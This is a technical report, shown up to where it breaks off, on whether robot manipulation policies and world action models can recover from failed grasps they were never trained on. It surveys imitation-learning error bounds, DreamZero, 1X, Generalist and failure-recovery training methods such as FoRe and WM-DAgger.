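# Can learned physical models let robots recover from failures absent from their training, and is it safe to rely on them?

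## What recovery from failure means for a robot trained by demonstration

Many robots that handle objects now learn their movements from examples instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. A person steers the arm through a task many times while software records the camera images and the arm's movements. Each recording is called a demonstration. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar images. The trained network, called a policy, turns camera images, the state of the robot's joints and gripper, and an instruction into movements. This method is called imitation learning, and its simplest form is behaviour cloning.

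Suppose a robot trained by demonstration is told to put a cup on a shelf. The arm reaches out, but the gripper closes just beside the cup. The arm lifts anyway, moves to the shelf and opens its empty gripper where the cup should go. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same failure in simulation, in which an arm missed a black bowl and carried its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate.

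The robot enters a failure state when its fingers close on air instead of the cup. A failure state is a situation, caused by the robot's own action, in which continuing the current plan will not complete the task. If the cup shifts a few millimetres but still ends up between the fingers, the plan works, and Liu and colleagues would count the shift as normal variation. They also require that some sequence of movements could still complete the task, so a cup smashed on the floor doesn't count, although most people would call it a failure. Recovery means completing the original task from a failure state without human help. Opening the gripper and going back for the cup is only the start of recovery, because the cup still has to reach the shelf.

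The robot carried on, even though its cameras showed an empty gripper, because its policy had not learned to connect that picture with the movement of going back. Many current policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the arm completes before the policy next updates its plan. In the tests of Liu and colleagues, the arm receives 20 commands a second and a chunk is normally eight commands long, so the arm moves for 0.4 seconds at a time without responding to the cameras. The policy then uses new images to produce the next chunk. This is still closed-loop control, meaning control that responds to feedback, because each chunk depends on what the previous one did to the scene. If the trip to the shelf takes four seconds, the policy receives about ten new sets of images on the way, all showing the empty gripper.

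### Why imitation is weak at this point

Demonstrations mostly show people succeeding. In clean recordings, a gripper that has just closed near a cup always lifts next. A policy that lifts whenever the gripper has closed fits these recordings perfectly, and so does one that lifts only when the gripper holds a cup. The two policies behave differently only after a miss, and the recordings contain few misses or none.

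The problem is about as old as training by demonstration. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van by imitating a human driver. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the network would never see an example of getting back to it. Pomerleau therefore shifted and rotated each camera image in software to create 14 extra views, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to six degrees off course. A simple steering model supplied the correct steering for each view. This worked because the camera's position above the ground was known, so the views and corrections could be calculated with geometry. It is hard to see an equivalent for a robot that reaches for a cup and misses, because the right correction depends on where the fingers are, how the cup has moved and what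 it is touching.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, measured on the states that the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the total cost over the task. Then:

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

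The worst-case error grows with the square of T because the policy has T chances to make a mistake, each with probability ε, and each mistake can lead to up to T more. After a mistake, the policy may be in states for which it has no examples, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert once in 1,000 commands (ε = 0.001) on a task of 200 commands (T = 200), which takes ten seconds at 20 commands a second. Its extra cost can reach 40, a fifth of the cost of failing at every step. This is an upper limit, but errors in real problems can reach a substantial fraction of it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a formula for a sequence-prediction example in which each wrong output becomes the next input. With the same ε and T, the formula gives about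 18 expected mistakes.

Their remedy is to change where the examples come from. The algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), starts by training a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. Those labels join the old data, a new policy trains on everything, and the cycle repeats. For the cup robot this means letting it miss, and then having a person attach "open, move back, try again" to the images of the empty gripper. Under their conditions, the bound becomes:

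J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate on the policy's own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With u = 1 and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is 0.2 instead of 40. DAgger also adds a term that does not grow with T, so the comparison is about rates of growth and is not a forecast for any particular robot.

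The bound depends heavily on u. Suppose a person who took over after the missed grasp would need two seconds, or 40 steps, to reopen the gripper and pick up the cup. If each step counts as a full unit of cost, u is 40 and the bound is 8. If the slip sends the cup off the table, no expert can repair it, so u can be as large as T and the bound returns to 40. The advantage of labelling the policy's own states therefore exists only where the expert could have recovered.

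The two values of ε also measure different things. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve on the disordered states that a half-trained policy produces than on the orderly states an expert visits. The theory assumes that some policy in the family being trained can achieve that rate on the disordered states. It also assumes that the expert is willing to keep labelling for a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT.

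The mechanism shows up clearly in two video game experiments by Ross and colleagues. In a kart-racing game on a track floating in space, training on more laps by a human driver did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and none contained a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the plain imitator often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert had always jumped well before reaching the obstacle, so, as with the empty gripper, the data held no example of how to recover. These were linear controllers in games, and their numbers don't transfer to a modern robot arm.

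### How far the bounds hold

Later theory has both confirmed the quadratic figure and found conditions under which imitation can do better. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) found that, with no extra assumptions, even a learner that can query the expert cannot beat the quadratic rate. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain imitation can achieve a shortfall relative to the expert that grows only linearly with T, provided that the policy uses the same parameters at every step and is trained with the logarithmic loss, and that the expert is deterministic and within the family of policies under training. Under these conditions, querying the expert as DAgger does brings no improvement without further assumptions. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, their imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of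 the task.

In the worst case, errors grow faster with continuous actions, such as a robot arm's joint angles and speeds, than with discrete ones. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with task length, even in systems that look benign. If the physical system may be unstable, no method that learns only from fixed recordings can avoid this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the more optimistic analyses of discrete settings are a poor fit for continuous control, because they require the learner to estimate the expert's policy in information-theoretic distances (measures of how far apart two probability distributions are). This is infeasible with continuous actions, even for deterministic policies.

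In the experiments of *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, executing actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the compounding of errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that policies that recompute at every step from an older observation do about as well, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come simply from making fewer decisions. Chunks help keep a small error from growing, but they also delay the response to a grasp that has already failed, and Liu and colleagues find that shorter chunks help recovery.

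The figure of 40 therefore does not hold for robots in general. But the favorable result from Foster and colleagues concerns performance over whole runs, and a policy can perform well on that measure by seldom straying from the expert's path. The result does not guarantee what the policy will do on the rare occasion when the gripper is already empty.

### Four levels of recovery

Regrasping a cup that hasn't moved is much easier than clearing a blocked shelf. Liu and colleagues built LIBERO-Recover, a simulated benchmark, from failures of existing policies. It sorts recoveries into four levels by what the robot has to do before the task can continue.

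| Level | What the failure changed | What recovery requires | Example with the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, action retry | Nothing that matters | Essentially the same action again | The gripper closes beside the cup, which stays put; the robot reopens it and tries again |
| L2, action adaptation | The object's position or orientation, though it is still directly usable | A different grasp, approach or timing | The fingers nudge the cup round, and the robot has to approach from another side |
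| L3, object state recovery | The object itself, so that the task cannot continue directly | Restoring the object, then resuming | The cup tips over, and the robot has to stand it up before shelving it |
| L4, environmental recovery | Something else in the scene, which now blocks the task | Clearing the obstruction, then resuming | The arm knocks a cereal box in front of the shelf and has to move it away |

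The boundary between L2 and L3 depends on the task as much as on the object. A robot can put a juice carton lying on its side into a basket by changing its grasp angle, but if a fallen cup must stand upright on a shelf, the robot has to right it. The levels measure only difficulty, so an L1 retry can be more dangerous than an L3 recovery if somebody's fingers are next to the cup.

### VLAs, world models and WAMs

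A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy made by training a model already pretrained on images and text to output robot actions. The pretraining helps it connect the words "red mug" with the right part of an image. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, define a VLA as a function from past observations and an instruction to the next action chunk, with no explicit model of future states, and they describe most VLAs as reactive. *Foresight Without Seeing* (2026) adds that the training objective, predicting actions, does not by itself require a model to learn how a scene evolves. A VLA may well represent the difference between a full gripper and an empty one, but it still has to learn from its robot data how to respond to that difference.

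A world model is a learned model that predicts how a scene will change, often as future video. Given an image of a gripper beside a cup and the command to close and lift, a good world model would predict that the gripper rises and the cup stays on the table. It can also predict the movement of tracked points or a compressed numerical description of the scene. A world model does not move the robot by itself, and Lu and colleagues warn that a predicted future can look plausible even when a robot could not bring it about.

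A world action model (WAM) is a policy built on a pretrained video or world model that learns both how the scene will change and which actions to take. Some WAMs generate the future and the actions together, while others predict the future first and pass it to an inverse dynamics model, which infers the actions that would produce the change. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* distinguishes VLAs, which start from image-and-text pretraining, from WAMs, which start from a video or world model. The hope is that many hours of video of reaching hands and moving objects have already taught the model some of the physics that robot data are too scarce to cover.

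Despite the name, not every WAM predicts the scene at run time. *Foresight Without Seeing* describes WAMs that learn to do so during training but then output only actions, so after a missed grasp there may be no predicted future to inspect. Building on a world model also doesn't remove the need to train on a policy's own mistakes. *HINT-WAM* (2026) further trains the action part of a WAM on the states that the policy itself visits, an approach similar to DAgger.

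### Whether it recovers, why it recovers, and who depends on it

The cup robot would recover by opening its gripper, returning to the table, and grasping the cup securely on its second attempt. To measure how well a policy recovers, researchers can start it in a set of failure states and record how often it completes the original task. This success rate is hard to interpret without the level of the failures, since a policy can do decently at L1 and almost always fail at L4.

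Why the robot recovered is much harder to establish, because different causes can produce the same movement. The person who recorded the demonstrations may have fumbled a few grasps and corrected them, and the robot is imitating those corrections. Perhaps the arm drifted back until the images resembled the start of the task, and the policy began again. Or the pretrained model may have carried over some knowledge that a cup outside the fingers does not rise with them. Only the last explanation would support the hope behind WAMs, and it matters most for unseen failures, meaning failure states for which nobody knows of a correction in either the robot data or the pretraining data. Web-scale video surely contains people picking up things they have dropped, so anyone making a claim about unseen failures has to state how thoroughly the data were checked.

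Even if a robot recovers often and its recoveries have been correctly explained, it may not be safe for people to depend on them. A robot that stops over the table with an empty gripper has not recovered, but it may be safe. One that goes straight back for the cup may hit the hand of a person who has just reached in to help. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports a warning from a survey by Fudan University and partner institutions that a model which confidently predicts the wrong future can set off long chains of actions that are hard to stop. According to the same survey, such a model could also check a planned movement against physical rules before the arm carries it out.

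## The case that a learned physical model produces recovery

Supporters of world action models expect a robot to go back for a missed cup even if nobody ever steered it through that correction. They argue that ordinary video already contains plenty of corrections. People fumble with keys, drop spoons and reach again for things that roll away, and cameras record far more of this than a laboratory could record with a robot. A model trained to predict such video has to learn what usually follows a slip, and a policy built on that model might use that knowledge to recover from its own slips.

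In a developer article, NVIDIA summarises the advantage over VLAs as predicting how the world evolves instead of only describing it. For the robot to recover from missing the cup, the video has to supply knowledge of both physics and behaviour. The physical knowledge is that a cup outside the fingers stays on the table when the hand rises. The behavioural knowledge is that someone trying to shelve a cup reaches for it again after failing to pick it up. Physics alone would not make the robot try again, because a video of an empty gripper moving to the shelf while the cup stays behind is also physically possible.

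If the model has learned from video of thousands of different hands that a failed reach leads to another reach, that pattern could carry over to a robot, even if the video doesn't contain this particular gripper and cup. This is plausible, but none of the developers' reports discussed below counts the slips and second attempts in the training video. Most of the reports make claims about new tasks and new objects, and recovery has to be inferred from those claims.

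### How DreamZero turns predicted video into movement

The mechanism is easiest to follow in DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter WAM that Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA describe in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. They started with Wan2.1, a model already trained on web-scale video that generates video from a still image. They then trained it on about 500 hours of recordings of a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1, doing everyday jobs in homes, shops and offices under human control. They trained a separate version to control a single Franka arm using DROID, a public collection of robot recordings.

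DreamZero generates a short video of the future and the matching robot commands together. Ye and colleagues write this as a product of two probabilities:

p(future frames, actions | past frames, instruction, robot state) = p(future frames | past frames, instruction, robot state) × p(actions | past and future frames, robot state)

The first factor is video prediction, and the second is the inverse dynamics model. One network learns both together, because Ye and colleagues expected this to keep the video and the commands in closer agreement than two separate models would. Wan2.1 already predicted video well, so the robot data mainly had to teach it what this robot looks like in motion and which commands produce which movements.

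The first factor depends on the instruction and takes no proposed action as input, so DreamZero predicts what a robot carrying out the instruction would do next. Other world models predict the result of a candidate action, so a robot using one has to search through many candidates to find a good action. DreamZero generates a single continuation, which the arm follows. This saves the time of a search, but DreamZero never compares "lift" with "go back for the cup".

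The training method is flow matching. Let z₁ be a piece of real video in compressed numerical form, z₀ random noise, and t a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture

z(t) = t·z₁ + (1 − t)·z₀

and learns to output z₁ − z₀, the direction that leads from the noise to the real video. It learns the same for the commands. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and follows its own estimated directions for a few steps. During training the network always sees the true frames of the preceding chunks, and this matters for what happens at run time.

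Each action chunk holds 48 commands, executed at 30 a second, so it lasts 1.6 seconds. After the robot executes a chunk, DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with the camera's real frames and starts the next prediction from those. A video generator running without a robot has to build each new stretch on its own earlier output, so its mistakes accumulate. If DreamZero worked that way, a cup it had predicted in the gripper would still be there in the next prediction, even if the real gripper were empty.

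Speed was a serious obstacle. On a single processor, a simple version of DreamZero took about 5.7 seconds to generate one chunk. Ye and colleagues cut this to about 0.15 seconds using two NVIDIA GB200 processors and a variant called DreamZero-Flash, which removes the noise in one step instead of four. On a table-clearing task, the variant averaged 74% progress, against 83% for the four-step version. The network also computes while the arm moves, so the robot doesn't stop between chunks.

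### A missed grasp in the loop

Ye and colleagues did not test a missed grasp separately, but their design shows what would have to happen after one. Suppose DreamZero controls the cup robot. It generates a video of the gripper closing on the cup and lifting it, along with matching commands, but the fingers close beside the cup. If this happens half a second into the chunk, up to 1.1 seconds of commands for a successful lift remain, although the controller can switch to a newer chunk once one is ready. The delay probably does little harm on a clear table, but it could matter a lot if the cup is rolling towards the edge.

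The real frames then enter the network's memory. They contain evidence that the grasp failed, but it may be hard to see. *ACiT* (2026), which describes a policy that relies mainly on the robot's sense of its own joints, points out that the camera view is misleading after a failed grasp because the object is still in the workspace, only displaced. The joints give a clearer signal because the gripper has closed to its limit and the arm carries no load. DreamZero receives the robot's state as well as the images, so it has part of this signal. But it does not compare the video it discarded with the frames that replaced it. Nothing in the loop detects the failure, so any correction has to come from the next prediction.

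The argument for WAMs depends on that prediction. Recovery continues if the new video shows the gripper opening and returning to the cup, but fails if it shows the cup jumping into the fingers or the empty gripper moving towards the shelf. Ye and colleagues attribute most of DreamZero's failures to errors in the generated video, which the arm then follows faithfully. Web video may favour a second reach at this point, while robot recordings in which a closed gripper almost always lifts would favour carrying on. Nobody can tell from the design which influence is stronger.

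Some evidence suggests that the second influence can outweigh the first. *DexTacWAM* (2026) describes a WAM that predicts touch as well as images and was trained only on successful runs. Its predictions generally stayed plausible until the first mistake, then got worse along with the actions. This observation comes from looking through examples rather than from a count, but it weakens the case for expecting a WAM to predict well after a miss without having trained on misses. *iWAM* (2026) likewise shows a different WAM, FastWAM, missing a pen and then moving on to irrelevant objects instead of trying again. This is a single filmed run of the rival system in that paper's comparison, so it shows only that a WAM can fail this way.

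If the video does show the gripper going back, the inverse dynamics part has to find the commands, which is probably the easier half. Robots open their grippers every time they put something down, so most of the necessary movements are already in the data. Variety in the data helps. After training on 500 hours of varied recordings, DreamZero averaged 50% progress on simple handling tasks, against 33% after 500 hours of repetitive ones. Ye and colleagues say that DreamZero struggles with tasks that need better than centimetre precision, such as inserting a key, so a grasp that missed by a few millimetres might miss again.

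Memory also limits the second attempt. DreamZero's memory covers 6.6 seconds. While the first miss is within that window, the network could in principle aim differently. After that, the scene looks like the start of the task, and the network can repeat the same error indefinitely. Ye and colleagues did not evaluate tasks that require memory.

All this concerns a cup that is still standing. A tipped cup calls for an L3 recovery, which can be hard. In a simulation described by Liu and colleagues, a model already trained on recovery examples kept reaching for a piece of cheese and hitting the bowl in its way, without first moving the bowl.

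### 1X generates the whole plan first

The humanoid robot company 1X uses the same two components with much less feedback. In 1X's *From Video to Action* (2026), the home robot NEO receives an instruction and a single starting image, from which a 14-billion-parameter video model generates five seconds of future video. An inverse dynamics model then extracts the movements from the finished video, and NEO carries them out.

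The training relies heavily on video of people. After web-scale video, the video model learned from 900 hours of footage filmed from a person's point of view, then from 70 hours of NEO data, about 98.5% of it picking and placing. The inverse dynamics model was trained on 400 hours of robot recordings, including random play with no task. 1X reports that NEO could attempt two-handed tasks and interactions with people that were absent from its robot data, and concludes that the knowledge came from human video. If two-handed coordination can transfer this way, perhaps reaching again after a miss can too.

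The present system has little chance to use that knowledge. Generating the video takes 11 seconds and extracting the actions takes one more, so NEO needs 12 seconds of computation for five seconds of movement. If its hand misses the cup two seconds into the plan, NEO spends the remaining three seconds following a video in which the hand holds the cup. It could then start a new plan from a fresh image, but 1X lists replanning from new observations among its future work and expects it to help with recovery.

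A second plan might also repeat the first plan's mistake. 1X says its model sometimes generates overly optimistic videos of the task being completed, and that NEO can reach too far or not far enough even when the video shows success. It attributes this partly to pretraining on single-camera footage, which leaves the model poor at judging depth. Starting again from a new image would not remove that kind of error.

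1X ran 30 trials of each task and measured task success. In one study, the robot pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts when it executed the only video generated, and in 45% when 1X generated eight and chose the best. This supports the idea that better predicted video leads to better action. But the video is chosen before the robot moves, so the result doesn't show whether the robot can recover after a miss. 1X (2026) made a much bolder claim in a press release, saying that NEO could now "turn any request into an AI capability on demand", on the same day that its technical post left recovery to future work.

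### What DreamZero's trials measured

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two leading VLAs, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. For the AgiBot comparison, they took the released versions of the VLAs, which had already been trained on thousands of hours of robot data, and trained them further on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero. Each AgiBot figure below averages 80 runs, eight on each of ten tasks, in places and with objects absent from the training data. The Franka figures come from 40 runs.

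| Robot and tasks | Measure | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the training data | Average task progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, tasks absent from it | Average task progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, tasks absent from it | Average task progress | 49% | 33% |
| Franka, tasks absent from it | Completed tasks | 22.5% | 12.5% |

DreamZero's best support for the recovery argument is its results on tasks absent from the robot data, including untying shoelaces, ironing and taking a hat off a mannequin. These tasks call for movements that the robot data did not teach directly. The data may also not have taught the robot to go back for a missed cup, though the scene is otherwise familiar. If video pretraining helps with shoelaces, it is reasonable to expect some help with the cup.

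Smaller experiments also support this case. On simple handling tasks, a version of DreamZero built on a 5-billion-parameter video model made 21% progress, compared with 50% for the 14-billion version under the same training schedule, and the smaller model was more prone to generating things that weren't there. VLAs of both sizes, without earlier robot training, made no progress. Ye and colleagues also added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the tasks absent from training, with no robot commands attached, and average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so much of the gain could be due to chance. If the effect is real, developers might teach recovery by filming people who miss and try again. The result also suggests that general web video hadn't taught the model all it needed for these tasks, since adding footage of them improved its progress.

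None of these experiments isolates recovery. Task progress gives partial credit, for instance for the number of fruits packed out of ten. A robot can score 60% by packing six fruits at the first attempt and giving up on the others, or by missing repeatedly and correcting itself. Progress can also be much higher than completion, which recovery as defined here requires. On tasks absent from its training, the Franka scored 49% for progress but completed nine of 40 runs (22.5%). Ye and colleagues don't report how many grasps failed, or how many runs with failed grasps still succeeded.

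The DreamZero paper also doesn't report checking the 500 hours of AgiBot training data for corrections. The data contain about 7,200 episodes, averaging 4.4 minutes and some 42 small subtasks each, or roughly 300,000 subtasks. If the operators fumbled and repaired one subtask in a hundred, DreamZero would have trained on about 3,000 robot corrections paired with the right commands. So even a clear case of DreamZero regrasping a cup would not, by itself, show recovery from an unseen failure.

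In *ACiT*, a robot misses a cube, backs off and picks it up on the second attempt, which the paper attributes to back-off-and-retry segments in the demonstrations. In *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), by contrast, a VLA trained on 50 simulated tasks with no recovery data sometimes reopened its gripper after closing it on air, though this was rare and hardly changed the success rate. A policy without a video-prediction backbone can therefore show a hint of untaught recovery, so a filmed retry by a WAM is weak evidence for learned physics.

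### Rhoda's closed loop

Rhoda AI claims more directly than 1X that its robots can adapt. According to The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026), the company pretrains on hundreds of millions of videos and then adds a little robot data, sometimes only ten hours for a new task. Its "direct video action" model predicts future video, converts the prediction into actions, executes them and observes the scene again, repeating this cycle every few hundred milliseconds. RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, a podcast episode with Rhoda's researchers, puts the pretraining data at hundreds of years of video.

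This loop resembles DreamZero's, and it would let a robot respond to a missed grasp far sooner than 1X's five-second plans allow. Rhoda says that its robots adapt to real-world variation in ways that conventional approaches struggle to achieve. The published evidence is a manufacturing trial in which a robot processed components in under two minutes per cycle without human help. The result is commercially useful, and the robot may well have corrected some slips, but the report does not give the number of cycles, misses or recoveries.

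Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that repurposing video generators designed for digital content is inherently inadequate for physical environments, so they built their video-action model, LingBot-VA 2.0, for robots from the ground up. If they are right, the recovery argument could hold for a suitable world model but fail for one that learned mainly to make videos look convincing.

### Generalist's improvising robots

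The most striking claims about recovery come from the robotics company Generalist, which announced its GEN-1 model in April 2026. In one example, a robot sorting car parts bumps a washer and no longer has a proper grip on it. The robot may set the washer down and grasp it again, push it partly into a slit to turn it, or use its other hand. Generalist calls this improvisation and says such behaviours are well outside the training distribution.

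These examples come from descriptions and films. Generalist counted only task success, which averaged 99% across several tasks, against 64% for its previous model. One robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human intervention. Long runs like this suggest recovery, because a robot that gets stuck after every missed grasp could complete 1,800 cycles only if it never missed. But a robot that seldom misses would produce the same record as one that misses more often and always corrects itself. Generalist doesn't say how many grasps failed, or how often the washer slipped and the robot recovered it.

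GEN-1 also doesn't appear to be a world model. Generalist describes it as a large multimodal model that emits actions, fully redesigned after the team had worked on both VLAs and world models. The company tracked the pretraining of its successor, GEN-1.5, by the error in predicting the next action. It does not describe either model as predicting how the scene will change. By that description, neither is a WAM in the sense used here, and their successes are stronger evidence for the value of huge amounts of physical experience than for the value of video prediction.

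GEN-1's training may have included these corrections. Its base model learned from people who wore low-cost recording devices during millions of activities, and the dataset now exceeds half a million hours. If the wearers fumbled and corrected a grasp just once an hour, it would contain around 500,000 corrections, each with the hand movements that fixed the problem. Generalist then improved GEN-1 with human guidance and reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Either stage could have exposed it to missed grasps. Without a search of the data, it is therefore hard to accept that a regrasp was outside the training distribution.

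Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, offers partial evidence that a learned physical model produces recovery. The company trained GEN-1.5 on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. Given a dustpan instead, the robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched 1,891,392 pretraining scenes and found little resemblance even in the closest matches. In another film, the robot uses its other hand to remove a Lego brick stuck to its fingertips, which is closer to recovery from a failure.

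Generalist says that GEN-1.5 corrects its own mistakes more often than GEN-1 did, and that it does so more often after fewer steps of task-specific training. It suggests that a lightly adapted model stays closer to its pretraining and can draw on a wider range of behaviour. This would be good evidence that pretraining supplies the corrections if the company published the correction rates. It instead reports task success on ten short tasks, which averaged 59% after a single demonstration with no further training and 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task.

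The dustpan search is the most serious attempt by any of these developers to show that a behaviour was new. The same method would be less convincing for a missed grasp, because Generalist matched scenes by their language descriptions, and a half-second fumble while packing a box is unlikely to have its own description. A search for "closes on air, then grasps again" could find nothing even if the recordings contained thousands of examples.

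## The case that recovery has to be trained

Learned physics is only one possible explanation when a robot reopens its gripper and goes back for a missed cup. The opposing view is that a policy that imitates people and keeps receiving new images will sometimes try again, whether or not it has learned why the first attempt failed. These second attempts are unreliable, so developers who want dependable recovery have to let the robot fail, either physically or in a model, and train it on what it should have done next.

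### Simpler explanations for a second attempt

A robot that seems to recover without being trained to may be copying a correction in its training data. If an operator fumbles a grasp, tries again and gets the cup onto the shelf, the recording ends in success, so anyone who sorts recordings by outcome will keep it. Such recordings are probably rare, however. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings, consists mainly of successful runs, and *Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that human videos underrepresent the failures that robots have. Hidden corrections therefore explain why a robot occasionally regrasps more easily than why it would do so reliably.

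A policy without memory may also start the task over. Suppose the gripper misses the cup and then opens again, with the arm above the table and the cup still standing in front of it. If the policy uses only the latest images, it can't distinguish this scene from the start of the task, so it reaches for the cup. It is repeating its usual first movement, although an observer would see a second attempt. This can explain L1 retries, and many L2 adaptations too, because demonstrations usually show the object in various positions. It can't explain how a policy sets a tipped cup upright, unless some demonstrations began with a tipped cup.

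Chance can do some of the work as well. Policies trained by flow matching start each action chunk from random noise, so the same images can lead to different movements. After a miss, the arm may wander until the scene resembles something in the demonstrations, and the policy then carries on from there. If each new chunk has a probability p of bringing the arm back to a familiar state, the probability that at least one of n chunks does so is:

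1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A robot that acts in chunks of 0.4 seconds produces 50 of them in 20 seconds. Even if p is only 5%, the arm has a 92% chance of getting back to a familiar state in that time. This estimate is generous because it treats the chunks as independent and assumes that none of them knocks the cup over. But it shows how frequent feedback could turn a small chance of recovery per chunk into a respectable overall rate.

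### A contest with almost no corrections in its data

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated housework, is useful for studying whether robots can recover from failures without being taught to, because its demonstrations, unusually, show only successful attempts. Whenever a human operator failed at a step, the software removed the failed attempt by rolling the simulation back to the start of that step. Entrants received 10,000 of these demonstrations, covering 50 tasks and more than 1,200 hours.

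*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* describes the winning entry, a modified version of the VLA π0.5. It scored 26% with partial credit and fully completed 12.4% of the held-out runs (ten per task). One of its most common failures was closing the gripper without grasping anything and then getting stuck, because it rarely reopened the gripper without being trained to.

The team then added a hand-written rule. Software estimated which stage of the task the robot had reached. If the gripper was closed at a stage where no demonstration of that task had it closed, the software treated the grasp as failed and opened the gripper fully. On selected tasks where missed grasps were common, this rule alone roughly doubled the success rate.

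The rule only opens the gripper, so the learned policy still had to approach the object again, close on it and lift it, which it evidently could often do. It lacked the small movement that would have put it back in a familiar scene, as one would expect if the policy regrasps by starting over. A policy that had learned what to do when the gripper is empty should not have needed the rule. However, π0.5 is a VLA, and a WAM might have done better.

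The same team also reports a result more favourable to untaught recovery. Models trained on a single task showed none, but the same architecture trained on all 50 tasks recovered in many ways, such as by picking up fallen objects, and the team considers this a key factor in its improvement. The likely reason is that some tasks teach movements that serve as recoveries in others. For example, some of the tasks involve picking things up from the floor, and a policy that has learned to do so can use the same movement after dropping something. This is a real form of generalisation that needs varied robot data but no video prediction.

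In the contest, the team found that randomness in the generated movements worked surprisingly well when the robot had to keep searching for something, although it could also send the robot over the same area repeatedly. At other times, a small deviation from the demonstrated path made the robot move randomly or stop completely.

None of this comes from a controlled experiment. The team says it put winning ahead of rigorous comparisons, and it gives no count of recoveries. The policy also started from π0.5's pretrained weights, and corrections in the pretraining data could explain some of the gripper reopening.

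### Robots that carry nothing

The hand-written rule can miss a failed grasp by the cup robot. Once the robot appears to have reached the carrying stage, a closed gripper is normal, so the rule will not fire even if the gripper is empty. In *FoRe*, Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied this failure, in which a VLA misses the object and continues to the destination.

Peng and colleagues suggest that the policy relies too heavily on the arm's position. In successful demonstrations, an arm at a certain height with its gripper closed is always carrying something, so its joint readings predict the next movement very well. After a miss, the arm reaches almost the same position with nothing in its gripper. The camera images differ, but if the policy has learned to rely on joint readings, it gives the carrying movement a higher probability than a retry. They didn't test this possible cause separately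 from the lack of retries in the data.

The FoRe system measures force at the gripper. It uses these readings to split each demonstration into a grasping part and a carrying part, and trains a separate policy on each. While the robot is carrying an object, a controller checks for near-zero force when the gripper is still commanded to hold. That combination means the object is no longer in the gripper, so the controller switches to a third policy trained for retries.

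To train the retry policy, Peng and colleagues create missed grasps. They place the arm in a position from early in the carrying part of a demonstration, but leave the object where it was before the grasp. The policy makes several attempts from this state. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the object stays in the gripper during a test lift and 0 otherwise, and training makes the movements in the better attempts more likely.

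Peng and colleagues tested versions of the system with some parts removed, using a VLA called VLA-Adapter and a simulated robot with a suction gripper. They ran each version 1,100 times across 22 tasks.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 69.2% |
| Separate grasping and carrying policies, no retries | 76.2% |
| The same, repeating the ordinary grasping policy after a failure | 82.4% |
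| The same, using the policy trained on missed grasps | 87.6% |

Retries added 11.4 points. Slightly more than half of that gain came from running the ordinary grasping policy again, with a force sensor and a rule for when to start over but no training on failures. Training on missed grasps added the remaining 5.2 points. The claim that recovery has to be trained is therefore too strong for the simplest failures.

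The full system also helped on a physical arm with a vacuum gripper, tested 40 times per task. Average success rose from 26.7% to 51.7% with VLA-Adapter, and from 48.3% to 70.0% with π0.5. However, the system depends on the gripper touching the object. If the fingers close beside the cup without touching it, the force never rises and the controller stays in the grasping stage. This keeps the robot from moving to the shelf without the cup, but it also keeps the retry policy from starting.

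Peng and colleagues also mention a related system, ReCoVLA, in which a vision-language model detects the failure and activates a learned policy that corrects the original policy's movements.

### WM-DAgger generates the way back

FoRe needs a simulator or a physical robot to practise failures on. A world model can take the place of either. *WM-DAgger* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human labelling in DAgger with generated video of an arm that has strayed and is coming back.

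1. A person performs the task up to 20 times with a handheld gripper that carries a camera. For each task, someone also spends five minutes moving the gripper around and handling objects with no particular goal, which produces "play data".
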